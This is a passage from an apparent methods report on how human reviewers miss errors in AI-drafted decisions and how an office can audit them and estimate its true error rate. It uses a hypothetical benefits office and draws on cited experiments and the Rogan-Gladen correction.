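Raters were about as accurate overall with Sonnet's help (61.7%) as without it (62.5%). But on the questions Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, raters' accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it. Raters with Gemini's help were slightly more accurate overall, at 64.5%, but on the questions Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

The loss is hard to see in the overall figure because raters with help did better on the questions Sonnet got right. They gave about 220 fewer correct answers on the roughly 1,370 questions Sonnet got wrong, and about 190 more on the other 2,580 or so. Overall accuracy becomes even more misleading as the AI improves. If Sonnet had been right 96% of the time and raters had behaved the same way on each type of question, help would have raised their accuracy from about 75% to 81% while cutting their catch rate by nearly half.

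When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its candidates was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time in the lie-detection questions, and 16% of the time when judging which of two replies a person had preferred. They would have done better by picking at random. They did not know how Sonnet had ranked the candidates, so perhaps its rationale for the wrong one was more persuasive.

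Shi and colleagues ran the arrangements as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned raters at random, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the help they received. They also classed the model as wrong based on the answer it gave alone, which was not always the advice that raters saw. In two of the eight sets of questions, the model could search the web when answering alone but not when helping raters.

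A lower catch rate could mean that people check less or that they check the wrong things. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded everything their 36 programmers did, and the recordings show where checking failed for the 71 silent defects.

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked something that the task's requirements put at risk | 40 |
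| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

Participants repaired two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28. They missed most of the others because of what they chose to check. In 23 cases they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Similarly, an office that records whether reviewers opened the supporting documents would not learn whether they compared the right figures.

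Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had fixed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases in which they left one in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes where they caught it, though repair time must account for part of the difference. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

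Some of the tasks contained an obvious failure that the compulsory tests exposed. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive, since only six people were in the second group and some defects were much harder to find than others. Overall, participants caught about two in five silent defects whether or not they had already met an obvious failure. If alertness does fade after a single correct output, it would rarely help in the benefits office, where a draft that follows a wrong one has a 96% chance of being right.

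Learning about their own mistakes may have helped participants more. After three tasks, they saw which of their solutions had failed. They resolved 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it, although practice may account for some of the improvement. One participant said that failing a task that had seemed fine "made me think there might be a trap". The office's reviewers get no such feedback on the 8 wrong drafts they approve each month, unless the office seeds errors and tells them which ones they missed.

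Further research does not always help a reviewer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had 106 freelancers use the internet to check answers from GPT-4, an older model. The questions covered law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. After their research, the freelancers were more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones.

### Effort, attitudes and the direction of the error

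Correcting a draft usually takes more work than approving it. Beck and colleagues randomly assigned some of their 2,784 participants to type in the right value whenever they rejected one of the AI's figures, while the others only had to mark the figure as wrong. Those who had to type a value rejected fewer figures and let more errors through.

They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse, and it was slightly higher in the raw data (68% compared with 66%). As with rare targets, people had become less willing to object. If the benefits office made its reviewers justify every change in writing, they would probably spoil fewer good drafts but also catch fewer bad ones.

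Attitudes to AI had a larger effect. Among participants who had answered a survey about AI a week before the task, those with less favourable views caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed from enthusiasts in other ways.

Sceptics had an advantage partly because errors were so common. Four of the seven figures that Beck and colleagues scored for each person were wrong. In the benefits office, suppose that 20 of 500 drafts are wrong, and that a sceptical reviewer catches 75% of wrong drafts and spoils 4% of correct ones, while a trusting reviewer catches 60% and spoils 1%. The sceptic makes 15 corrections and about 19 new errors, and the trusting reviewer makes 12 corrections and about 5 new errors. The sceptic therefore leaves about 24 wrong decisions,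 compared with about 13 for the trusting reviewer.

Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate tenth, but this made no measurable difference. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or participants may already have been doing their best.

Reviewers may also treat an error differently when it comes from an AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was too harsh in one version, where the exercise deserved 8, and too lenient in the other, where it deserved 2. Teachers could work out the right mark from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI,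 then asked them for their own mark.

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points off. In the harsh version, teachers were off by an average of 1.4 points when they thought a colleague had given the mark and 1.6 points when they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the extra error at 0.3 points, or 22%. In the lenient version, the averages were 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

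The extra deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The estimates for these groups overlap with those for other teachers, so the comparisons are less certain than the main result. Even so, an office's most technically confident staff may not be its best reviewers.

There is only weak evidence for Goulas and colleagues' view that teachers accepted harsh AI marks because they saw the AI as competent. The researchers asked teachers for their opinions only after the grading, and in both versions teachers on average rated the AI as less able than a human colleague.

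In a benefits office, a harsh mark corresponds to an award that is too low. The experiment gives some reason to expect reviewers to be slower to raise such an award if an AI drafted it than if a colleague did. It also shows that the direction of an error matters, since teachers ended up further from the fair mark in the lenient version under both labels. An office may therefore catch underpayments and overpayments at different rates.

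### Reviewers who reject correct answers

Other research finds that people rely on AI too little. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI systems. On some questions, the players agreed on their own answer, saw suggestions from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. They made 1,440 such decisions.

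The final answer was right 81% of the time, up from 43% for the players' first answer. An AI picked at random would have been right 59% of the time. When players were wrong at first and an AI had the right answer, they failed to adopt it in 3.7% of cases. When they were right at first, they switched to a wrong AI answer in 1.5% of cases. By this measure, they rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, although both mistakes were rare.

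Players were much less willing to change their answers when one AI agreed with them. When one AI falsely confirmed their wrong answer and the other gave the right one, they failed to switch about 60% of the time.

The 1.5% excludes the decisions, about half of the total, in which players had no answer of their own or were unsure. In those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time, and the AI was right 73% of the time. This suggests that players accepted a wrong answer they could not judge in roughly one in eight of all decisions. Gor and colleagues don't count these as over-reliance, because the players had no right answer to give up, but in the office's terms they are missed errors.

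Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people answered difficult questions with a chatbot's help, and found signs of the same strategy. People could do well by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest. This raises average accuracy but catches no errors on questions the person cannot answer. As models get better, a larger share of their remaining errors is likely to be on such questions.

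There is also evidence that people override correct AI outputs. Recchia and colleagues had a group of online participants answer difficult questions after discussing them with GPT-3.5. The participants were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, one correct figure looked wrong to anyone who did not know the two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and 79% of participants wrongly overrode it.

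Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both were partly based on the same image.

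People might distrust an AI's answer and still not look hard for its mistakes. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too weakly to an AI's predictions but put in less effort when the AI was confident.

Whether people trust an AI too much or too little seems to depend largely on what they can see for themselves. The radiologists and trivia players were skilled and formed their own view. The players also saw during the game whether the AIs had been right. A benefits reviewer starts from a finished draft, may not know the rule and seldom hears whether the decision was correct. This is closer to the conditions in which people missed errors.

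However, the experiments by Shi, Dissanayake, Beck, Goulas, Gor and their colleagues all involved far more errors than the office's 4%.

| Setting | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Outputs each person or team judged |
|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | All | 1 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 4 in 6 | 6 |
| Beck and colleagues | 4 in 7 of those scored | 10 |
| Gor and colleagues | About 41% | About 160 per team |
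| Shi and colleagues | About 35% | About 86 on average |
| Benefits office | 4% | 500 a month, shared among reviewers |

Researchers use frequent errors because rare ones make experiments expensive. If Beck and colleagues had made 4% of the figures wrong, the average participant would have seen less than one error across ten figures. The older research suggests that catch rates fall when errors are rare and the work goes on for longer. If so, these experiments would overstate the share of errors that office reviewers catch. However, trained caseworkers know more about their rules than online workers know about emissions reports, so they may catch more.

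### From a clean log to less checking

When a reviewer misses an error, the log records an approval. If reviewers become less attentive, the log therefore shows fewer corrections, just as it would if the AI had improved. Managers who think the AI has improved may schedule fewer reviews, and reviewers who think so may check less closely. Both changes reduce the number of logged corrections further.

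Suppose the office's catch rate falls from 60% to 40%. Because the log now shows fewer errors, its managers halve the number of reviews, and the catch rate then falls to 30%. The model's error rate stays at 4% throughout.

| Reviews a month | Catch rate | Corrections in the log | Corrections as a share of reviews | New silent errors a month | Time for a 95% chance of catching the holiday-pay mistake once |
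|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% | 12 | 2.4% | 388 | 2 months |
| 500 | 40% | 8 | 1.6% | 392 | 3 months |
| 250 | 40% | 4 | 1.6% | 396 | 6 months |
| 250 | 30% | 3 | 1.2% | 397 | 8 months |

The number of silent errors hardly rises, because the office was already reviewing so few drafts. The main harm is that the office takes longer to notice a repeated mistake. The AI would make the holiday-pay mistake about 400 times before the office had a 95% chance of catching it at least once, compared with 100 times at the start. In an office that reviewed every draft, a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 30% would do much more direct damage, raising the number of silent errors from 160 to 280 a month.

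Less attentive reviewers can also hide a rise in the model's error rate. If that rate rose from 4% to 6% while the catch rate fell from 60% to 40%, reviewers would still log 12 corrections in 500 reviews, but new silent errors would increase from 388 to 588 a month.

Researchers have observed parts of this loop, but not all of it. The experiments show directly that people miss errors and often feel confident when they do. Missed errors also make the log look cleaner, which needs no experiment to establish.

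Evidence is mixed on whether an apparently good record makes people trust an AI more. In the trivia tournaments, teams could also mute an AI or let it answer some questions without seeing its answer first. They muted an AI less when it had recently done well, and its recent accuracy best predicted whether they would mute it. When they did mute one, they did so later than ideal in 73% of cases, and it might already have lost them points by then. Unlike the office's managers, these teams judged the AI on its actual record.

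People who miss an AI's errors may also overrate it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports an experiment in which some of an AI's advice was biased. Participants who accepted more of the biased advice also tended to find the AI more helpful, with a correlation of 0.43. Failing to notice the mistakes may have raised their opinion of the AI, or they may have trusted it too much already to notice them.

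Beck and colleagues found no sign that trust forms quickly. They made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, and this had no meaningful effect on how people treated the next seven. They had expected a difference, and some earlier research they cite found that people rely on a system more if they see its strengths before its weaknesses. Three figures may be too few to change anyone's mind, especially as nobody told the participants which figures were correct. The experiment counts against the idea that a short run of good outputs is enough to build trust, though a reviewer who has approved thousands of drafts is in a different position.

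There is better evidence that people check less when they think an AI is reliable. Parasuraman and colleagues observed this in people who had other tasks, and the fact-checkers worked less when the AI was confident. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom recalled checking an AI's work carefully at first. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," the user said. Others said they deliberately checked less when a task was unimportant or time was short.

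The claim that managers reduce the review rate after seeing a clean log is an inference. None of these experiments varied the review rate or followed a workplace where managers set it according to the log. The muting decisions in the trivia tournaments are the closest evidence, but those players were deciding whether to let an AI act alone, not what share of its work to check.

It is therefore also unclear how a lower review rate would affect the catch rate. If the same staff reviewed 250 drafts instead of 500, they would have twice as long for each. Beck and colleagues found that participants who spent more time on the task caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. But if managers filled the extra time with other work, the reviewers would have less practice and more distractions. The table above assumes that the catch rate falls, but it could equally rise if the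 office left that time for checking.

Events outside the log can interrupt the loop. A conspicuous failure may make reviewers more careful, at least for a while, and a wave of complaints may lead managers to restore the reviews they cut. Both depend on someone outside the review process noticing the error, and people seldom complain about overpayments.

Reviewers are sometimes right to check less, because an AI that has really improved needs less checking. The managers in the example mistakenly treat the number of corrections as a measure of the AI's errors, when it also depends on how many of those errors reviewers catch.

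## Establishing what the right decision was

The managers in the example judged the AI by the corrections in the log. To count its errors, someone has to establish the right decision in each of a set of cases and compare it with the decision that took effect. "Right" can mean that a decision follows from the case file, fits the actual facts, turns out well or matches an expert panel's verdict. The same decision on a claim can be right by one of these standards and wrong by another.

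### One claim, four standards

Suppose a warehouse worker applies for a benefit that pays $900 a month minus half of the claimant's earnings. The latest payslip in the file shows monthly earnings of $1,000, so the AI drafts an award of $400, which takes effect without review. But the employer cut the worker's hours two weeks before the application, and the worker now earns $700 a month, so the award should be $550.

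| Standard | Verdict on the $400 award | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules applied to the file | Right | Whether the AI and reviewers handled the evidence correctly | Facts that the file omits |
| Facts in the world | $150 too low | Whether claimants get what they are due | Whether the office could have known |
| Later outcome, such as rent arrears | Depends on events | Whether harm followed the decision | Whether the decision caused the harm |
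| Expert panel | Probably right, unless a member questions the payslip's date | What experienced people would decide from the same evidence | Mistakes that the experts share |

The file standard takes the least work, because auditors can apply it at their desks. To apply the factual standard, they have to interview claimants and contact employers, as auditors of American food assistance do, and some facts are impossible to recover months later. A decision can also be wrong by the file but right by the facts. If the AI had misread the $1,000 on the payslip as $700, it would have drafted an award of $550, which happens to be what the worker is due.

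For each case it audits, an office can record whether the decision was right given the evidence in the file and whether it was right given the actual facts. If the decision was wrong given the file, the office needs a better AI or better reviewing. If it was right given the file but wrong given the facts, the office may need to collect better evidence, such as a more recent payslip.

Later outcomes are a poor guide to whether an award was correct. The award would be $150 too low whether the worker fell behind on the rent or avoided arrears by borrowing from a sister. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) distinguishes good outcomes from good decisions, because outcomes also depend on events that the decision-maker cannot control. Outcomes are more useful for judging predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay, but even then they are better evidence about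 a large group of decisions than about any single one.

Expert panels can be wrong too. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* compares AI models with a consensus of human raters on a score that summarises a patient's other illnesses. The two differed on about a quarter of the records, and in roughly a third of those the model correctly identified conditions that the human consensus missed or misclassified. *TRIAGE*, a work on evaluating clinical AI, warns that a model may score well for reproducing a historical bias in diagnosis.

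An office's claims about accuracy should match the standard it chooses. According to *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, experts' readings of an X-ray are an adequate standard for an AI that finds dark areas on X-rays, but not for one that is said to detect the disease. Similarly, if the office's auditors read only the file, they can report that 96% of decisions fit the file, but not that 96% of claimants received the right amount.

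### A sound audit, step by step

1. Draw cases at random from all the decisions that took effect, including refusals and cases that a reviewer has already approved.
2. Write down the standard, and have the auditors practise on cases outside the sample.
3. Give the auditors the application and the original documents. Hide the AI's draft and any summary it wrote, the reviewer's changes, the final decision and any later complaint.
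4. Have two people decide each case independently and submit their answers before seeing each other's.
5. Have a third person, who also cannot see the AI's output or the first decision, settle the disagreements and re-decide a random sample of the cases on which the two agreed.
6. Record the right answer, or record that it cannot be determined. Only then compare it with the decision that took effect.

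The sample has to include every kind of decision because errors may be concentrated in the kinds nobody checks. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) had a language model label 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not. About 95% of the jobs it labelled remote were remote according to the advertisement's text, so checking only those jobs would have made the model look excellent. But it missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote. Likewise, an office that audits only its awards will never find the people it wrongly refused. Choosing the cases the AI is least sure about causes a similar problem, because it can underrepresent errors in the answers the model is confident about (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*).

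Practice cases can reveal that auditors read the same rule differently. In *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a paper on AI that looks for money laundering, three people used the same instructions to grade 28 examples of the AI's reasoning. On one step, they passed 54%, 68% and 96% of the examples. Their agreement was only 0.10, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. One rater failed the step if the AI went on to clear an illicit transaction, while the other two judged the step separately from the verdict. None of them had necessarily made a mistake, and reading more carefully would not have made them agree.

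*EvoCowork* (2026), a test of AI on office tasks, describes a procedure for judging the AI's outputs. All the raters first scored eight practice outputs and discussed the wording of the scoring rules, and the researchers discarded those scores. Two raters then scored each real output, submitting their scores before seeing each other's, and a third settled any disagreement. None of the raters had helped create the tasks they judged. The equivalent rule in a benefits office would be that people do not audit cases they have reviewed.

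Auditors should not see information that could sway them, even if it did not come from the AI. Farahat found that when people could see the salary in a job advertisement, their judgements of whether the job was remote varied with pay about three times as steeply as when the salary was hidden. Farahat treats this result as suggestive, not conclusive. But hiding information can also remove evidence. Deleting every sentence that mentioned pay would have removed the reference to remote work from 6% to 12% of the advertisements. The office would have the same problem if it hid an AI-written summary that contained the only record of a phone call with the claimant.

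Some cases will remain unresolved because a document is missing or illegible. Suppose auditors examine 500 decisions and find 466 right and 19 wrong, but cannot determine whether the other 15 were right. The error rate is 3.8% if all 15 were right and 6.8% if all were wrong. Excluding the 15 gives 3.9%, which is accurate only if they were wrong as often as the rest. Cases with missing documents may well be wrong more often.

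Even a few unresolved cases can change a comparison. *Decided or Open?* (2026) compares a method for choosing software fixes with 16 alternatives. Only 3.9% of the candidate fixes had no verdict on whether they were correct, but they left four of the 16 comparisons undecided. Counting these fixes as incorrect, as is usual, would have hidden the problem. The method would have appeared to lead three of the four alternatives by 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points and tie with the other. An office comparing two versions of its AI, with error rates of 3% and 4%, could easily make the same mistake.

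### What happens when auditors see the AI's answer

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much an AI's suggestions change the standard used to judge it. In their experiments, 410 online workers read excerpts from community conversations and chose the themes that applied to each. In the main experiment, some workers saw themes suggested by GPT-4 and others saw no suggestions. Five people judged each excerpt, and a theme counted as correct if at least three chose it.

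Workers who saw no suggestions agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels, while workers who saw its suggestions agreed with 81% to 87%, depending on how the page presented them. The apparent error rate for the same labels therefore fell from 60% to between 13% and 19%. GPT-4's F1 score, which also accounts for labels it missed, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The workers also agreed with one another more when they saw suggestions. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% without suggestions to between 28% and 38% with them. High agreement among auditors who have seen the same draft is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

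Some suggestions may have drawn attention to themes people had overlooked, so part of the change could be an improvement. The task was also highly subjective, and Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists might be harder to sway than online workers. Caseworkers who apply fixed rules would probably show a smaller effect.

If the benefits office's auditors saw each decision before judging the case, they would be repeating the review. With the reviewers' catch rate of 60%, they would find about 12 of the 19 errors in a sample of 500 and report an error rate of 2.3% instead of 3.9%. If they caught only 31%, as participants in Beck and colleagues' study did with misapplied rules, they would report 1.2%.

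Researchers sometimes risk including undetected AI errors in the answers they treat as correct. The review *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease* found that one study of AI for extracting test scores from clinical notes used human-corrected ChatGPT output as its ground truth. The reporting guidelines *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* ask researchers to state whether the people who decided the correct answers could see the AI's results.

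### When the AI and a person disagree

An audit is unreliable if one person decides each case and every difference from the AI's answer is counted as an AI error, though this might save an office money. *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures* (Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2024) shows why. The researchers tested an AI system on 100 sepsis cases that University of California San Diego Health had already reported to the federal government. Staff had followed a 63-step procedure to determine whether each patient's care passed a national standard, failed it or fell outside its scope.

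The AI and the staff agreed on 90 cases. A physician who chaired the hospital system's sepsis committee examined the other 10 and concluded that the AI was right in four and the staff in six. The staff had overlooked notes of a suspected infection in two cases and signs of organ failure in two others. These mistakes had gone undetected even though nurses and then a physician check the work of outside analysts. Three of the AI's six errors arose because it lacked data, such as certain blood pressure readings. In another, it confused palliative radiation therapy with a decision to give only comfort care.

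*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes this result as human error in "nearly half" of the disagreements. There were only 10 disagreements, so the exact share is very uncertain, but other research has found the same kind of mistake. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, 35 apparent false alarms by an AI turned out to be errors by the human reviewers. Farahat found that in 86% of the cases where the model seemed to have wrongly labelled a job remote, the job was remote according to the advertisement and the employer's own entry was wrong.

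If the hospital had treated its staff's answers as correct, it would have measured an AI error rate of 10%. Adjudication showed that the AI was wrong in 6 of the 100 cases and the staff in 4. These figures are still minimums, because the AI and the staff may have made the same mistake in some of the 90 cases on which they agreed. The physician rechecked nine of those cases, chosen at random, and found no errors. But if nine of the 90 had been wrong, this check would have had a 37% chance of missing all of them.

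Human reviewers can make mistakes on the same cases as the model. In *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes*, at least one of two human reviewers also made an error in four of the eight cases the model got wrong. Some of the notes were hard to interpret, for example because they discussed several tumours when only one needed treatment.

Medical statisticians use the term "discrepant analysis" for rechecking only disagreements. It can clear the AI of an apparent error, but it can never reveal an error that the first person also made. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* shows that the method usually makes a laboratory test look better than it is, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says that experts typically advise against it. Still, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence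 as a medical device* found that some developers of AI for eye images had used a single human grader and adjudicated only the cases where the grader and the AI disagreed. To catch shared errors, the third auditor in the benefits office should also re-decide some of the cases without a disagreement.

*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports 92% agreement between the AI and expert reviewers in a later trial at the same hospital system. The reviewers examined each case "for agreement with the system". If they could see the AI's answer while doing so, the 92% may be too high. By then, the hospital system had also replaced the outside analysts with an AI whose work its own staff review, so it no longer routinely gets answers from people who have not seen the AI's.

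### Edits, appeals and partly known outcomes

An audit takes time, so an office may want to estimate its error rate from existing records, for example by counting how often reviewers edit the AI's drafts. But a low count, like a clean review log, may only mean that people are not looking closely, as Poursoltan and colleagues point out. The office's 12 corrections in 500 reviews would fit an AI error rate of 2.4% if reviewers caught every error, and 12% if they caught one in five.

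The amount of editing is no better as a measure. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a trial of AI-drafted medical notes in which 18% of 356 notes left something out and 11.5% contained invented information. People edited a median of 9% of the text. That figure doesn't show how much the edits mattered, because someone may rewrite a whole paragraph only for style or reverse a sentence's meaning by adding a missing "not". Evidence on how well people edit is also scarce. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) write in *From authoring to editing* that no study has measured whether trainee doctors catch errors in the AI-drafted notes they sign.

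Appeals come from claimants, so they can reveal errors that reviewers missed. But few overpaid claimants complain, and many underpaid ones never notice the error or are deterred by the paperwork. Suppose that half of the office's 388 silent errors are underpayments, that 10% of the people affected appeal and win, and that 2% of the people who received correct decisions appeal and lose. The office would then receive about 211 appeals, of which 19 would succeed. It could report that 9% of appealed decisions were wrong or that appeals overturned 0.2% of all decisions, but neither figure is close to the true error rate of 3.9%.

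Appeals can also succeed because of evidence the AI never had. The warehouse worker could win by producing a new payslip, even though the AI had handled the original file correctly. An office that counts this as an AI error is confusing whether the decision was right given the original file with whether it was right given all the evidence.

Later outcomes create a different problem when the decision determines whose outcome anyone can observe. A lender learns whether the applicants it approved repaid their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate a lending algorithm is for all applicants.

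Suppose the benefits office makes 7,000 awards and 3,000 refusals a month, and that 140 of the awards and 248 of the refusals are wrong. People who receive benefits must send in new evidence at renewal, so the office eventually discovers the wrong awards. People it refused send nothing. The office would conclude that its error rate is 2%, even though 8.3% of its refusals are wrong. A stricter AI could even appear to improve, because it would make fewer of the wrong awards that the office discovers and more of the wrong refusals that it doesn't.

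The lender cannot assume that refused applicants would have behaved like accepted ones with similar records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the decision-maker may have seen information missing from the records. A judge, for example, may have detained a defendant because of something said in court. Comparing that defendant with released defendants who have the same criminal history would then be misleading.

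Medicine has similar gaps. In six of the 13 studies that *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reviews, researchers counted only cancers that the screening had detected and did not check a cancer registry for those it had missed. Sometimes no registry could supply the missing outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with predictions of neurological recovery, where doctors' treatment decisions determine whether anyone can observe the patient's recovery. When recovery can't be observed, the researchers rely on experts' guesses about what would have happened.

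A benefits office is better placed than a lender to establish the right decision, because whether someone was entitled to a benefit does not depend on whether they received it. Auditors can therefore re-decide refusals in the same way as awards.

### Cases on which experts differ

Some disagreements remain after both auditors have read everything and corrected their slips. Suppose that under the benefit rules, "regular support" from relatives counts as income, and the warehouse worker's sister sent $200 in four of the past six months. One auditor counts the money and the other does not. If the rules and past rulings do not settle whether this support is regular, both answers are defensible.

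Specialists can disagree like this surprisingly often. Boussina and colleagues cite earlier research in which three reviewers applied the same national sepsis standard but agreed in only 36% of cases on when sepsis had begun. Some of those differences were probably slips, so an adjudicator should ask each auditor which document and which rule they relied on. Auditors will usually change their answer if they overlooked a page, but not if they read the rule differently.

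A majority vote produces a single answer but doesn't show how close the vote was, and the result can depend on the threshold. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, workers who saw no suggestions confirmed 40% of GPT-4's labels when three votes out of five were required, and 24% when four were required.

When auditors consider more than one answer defensible, the office can record all of them and count a decision as wrong only if it matches none. It should keep these cases separate from those that nobody can determine because evidence is missing, since a new document could resolve only the cases with missing evidence. The office can then also report the error rate under both the stricter and the more generous reading of the rule.

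Auditors who use this method accept each defensible decision on its own, so they can miss unequal treatment. If some caseworkers count the sister's money and others do not, people in the same situation will receive different amounts. An AI might apply one reading to everyone, which would be more consistent but would in effect let the AI settle a question of policy. Once the office notices the pattern, its managers can choose a reading and write it into the rules. Auditors should judge later decisions by the new rule but should not count earlier ones as errors for following the other reading.

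## Estimating the undetected error rate from a small sample

The benefits office's reviewers checked 500 drafts, of which 20 were wrong. They missed 8 of those and corrected the other 12, or 2.4% of the drafts they checked. If the office knows that its reviewers miss 40% of errors, it can divide 2.4% by 0.6 to estimate the true error rate of 4%, although a sample of 500 leaves a wide margin of error.

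### Correcting for missed errors

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive in a few lines:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

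- The observed rate is the share of checked drafts that reviewers change, here 2.4%.
- Sensitivity is the share of wrong drafts that they change. If every such change is a proper correction, this is the catch rate c, here 60%.
- Specificity is the share of correct drafts that they leave alone, or 1 − f. It is 100% as long as the wrongful override rate f is zero.

If a share e of drafts are wrong, and reviewers change a share c of the wrong drafts and a share f of the correct ones, the observed rate of changes is r = c·e + f·(1 − e). Solving for e gives e = (r − f) / (c − f). When f is zero, the office can divide the observed rate by the catch rate c, so an observed rate of 2.4% and a catch rate of 60% give an error rate of 2.4% / 60% = 4%.

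Ignoring or misjudging even a small f distorts the estimate. At f = 1%, the log would contain about 17 changes, including 5 to correct drafts. Dividing by 60% alone would give an error rate of 5.6%, while the full formula still gives 4%. If the office wrongly assumed that f was 2.5%, its 12 changes would give an error rate slightly below zero. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible result like this can be a sign that the assumed rates don't fit the data.

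At 95% confidence, 12 changes in 500 drafts are compatible with a long-run change rate between 1.4% and 4.1%. If the office knows that c is 60%, dividing both limits by 60% gives an error rate between about 2.3% and 6.9%. The month's 10,000 drafts would contain between 230 and 690 errors, of which reviewers corrected 12.

More reviews would narrow this range but not remove the need for the correction. With 120 changes in 5,000 drafts, the uncorrected range would be 2.0% to 2.9%, which excludes the true rate. The corrected range would be 3.3% to 4.8%. Farahat encountered the same problem when using AI-labelled job advertisements to estimate how much more remote jobs pay. In 200 resamples of the data, each with 35,618 advertisements, the usual 95% interval never contained the benchmark figure.

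The catch rate matters at least as much as the sample size. The same 12 changes support very different estimates:

| Assumed catch rate | Estimated error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4% | 1.4% to 4.1% |
| 80% | 3.0% | 1.7% to 5.2% |
| 60% | 4.0% | 2.3% to 6.9% |
| 40% | 6.0% | 3.4% to 10.4% |
| 30% | 8.0% | 4.6% to 13.8% |

The log contains no evidence for one row over another. Choi and colleagues show that this is a general problem when each case has only one human verdict and the reviewers' reliability is unknown. The observed rate gives one equation with three unknowns, e, c and f. To estimate e, the office needs repeated or adjudicated verdicts on some cases, or assumptions about its reviewers.

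If the office measures c on a limited number of known errors, that measurement adds uncertainty of its own. With n reviews, m known errors, an observed rate q and f = 0, the variance that Edwards and colleagues give for the estimate becomes:

[q(1 − q)/n + e²c(1 − c)/m] / c²

The second term comes from measuring c. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 known errors, the interval would widen only slightly, from 2.3%–6.9% to about 2.2%–7.3%. If they caught 6 of 10, it would be about 1.9%–8.5%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the symmetrical interval Rogan and Gladen suggested performs poorly, so these intervals use a logarithmic scale.

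Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate can make a corrected estimate even less precise. In an example by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study had found a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, and correcting for these lowered the rate to 2.4%. But the specificity estimate was based on only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected rate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the rate itself, and most of that error came from uncertainty about the specificity.

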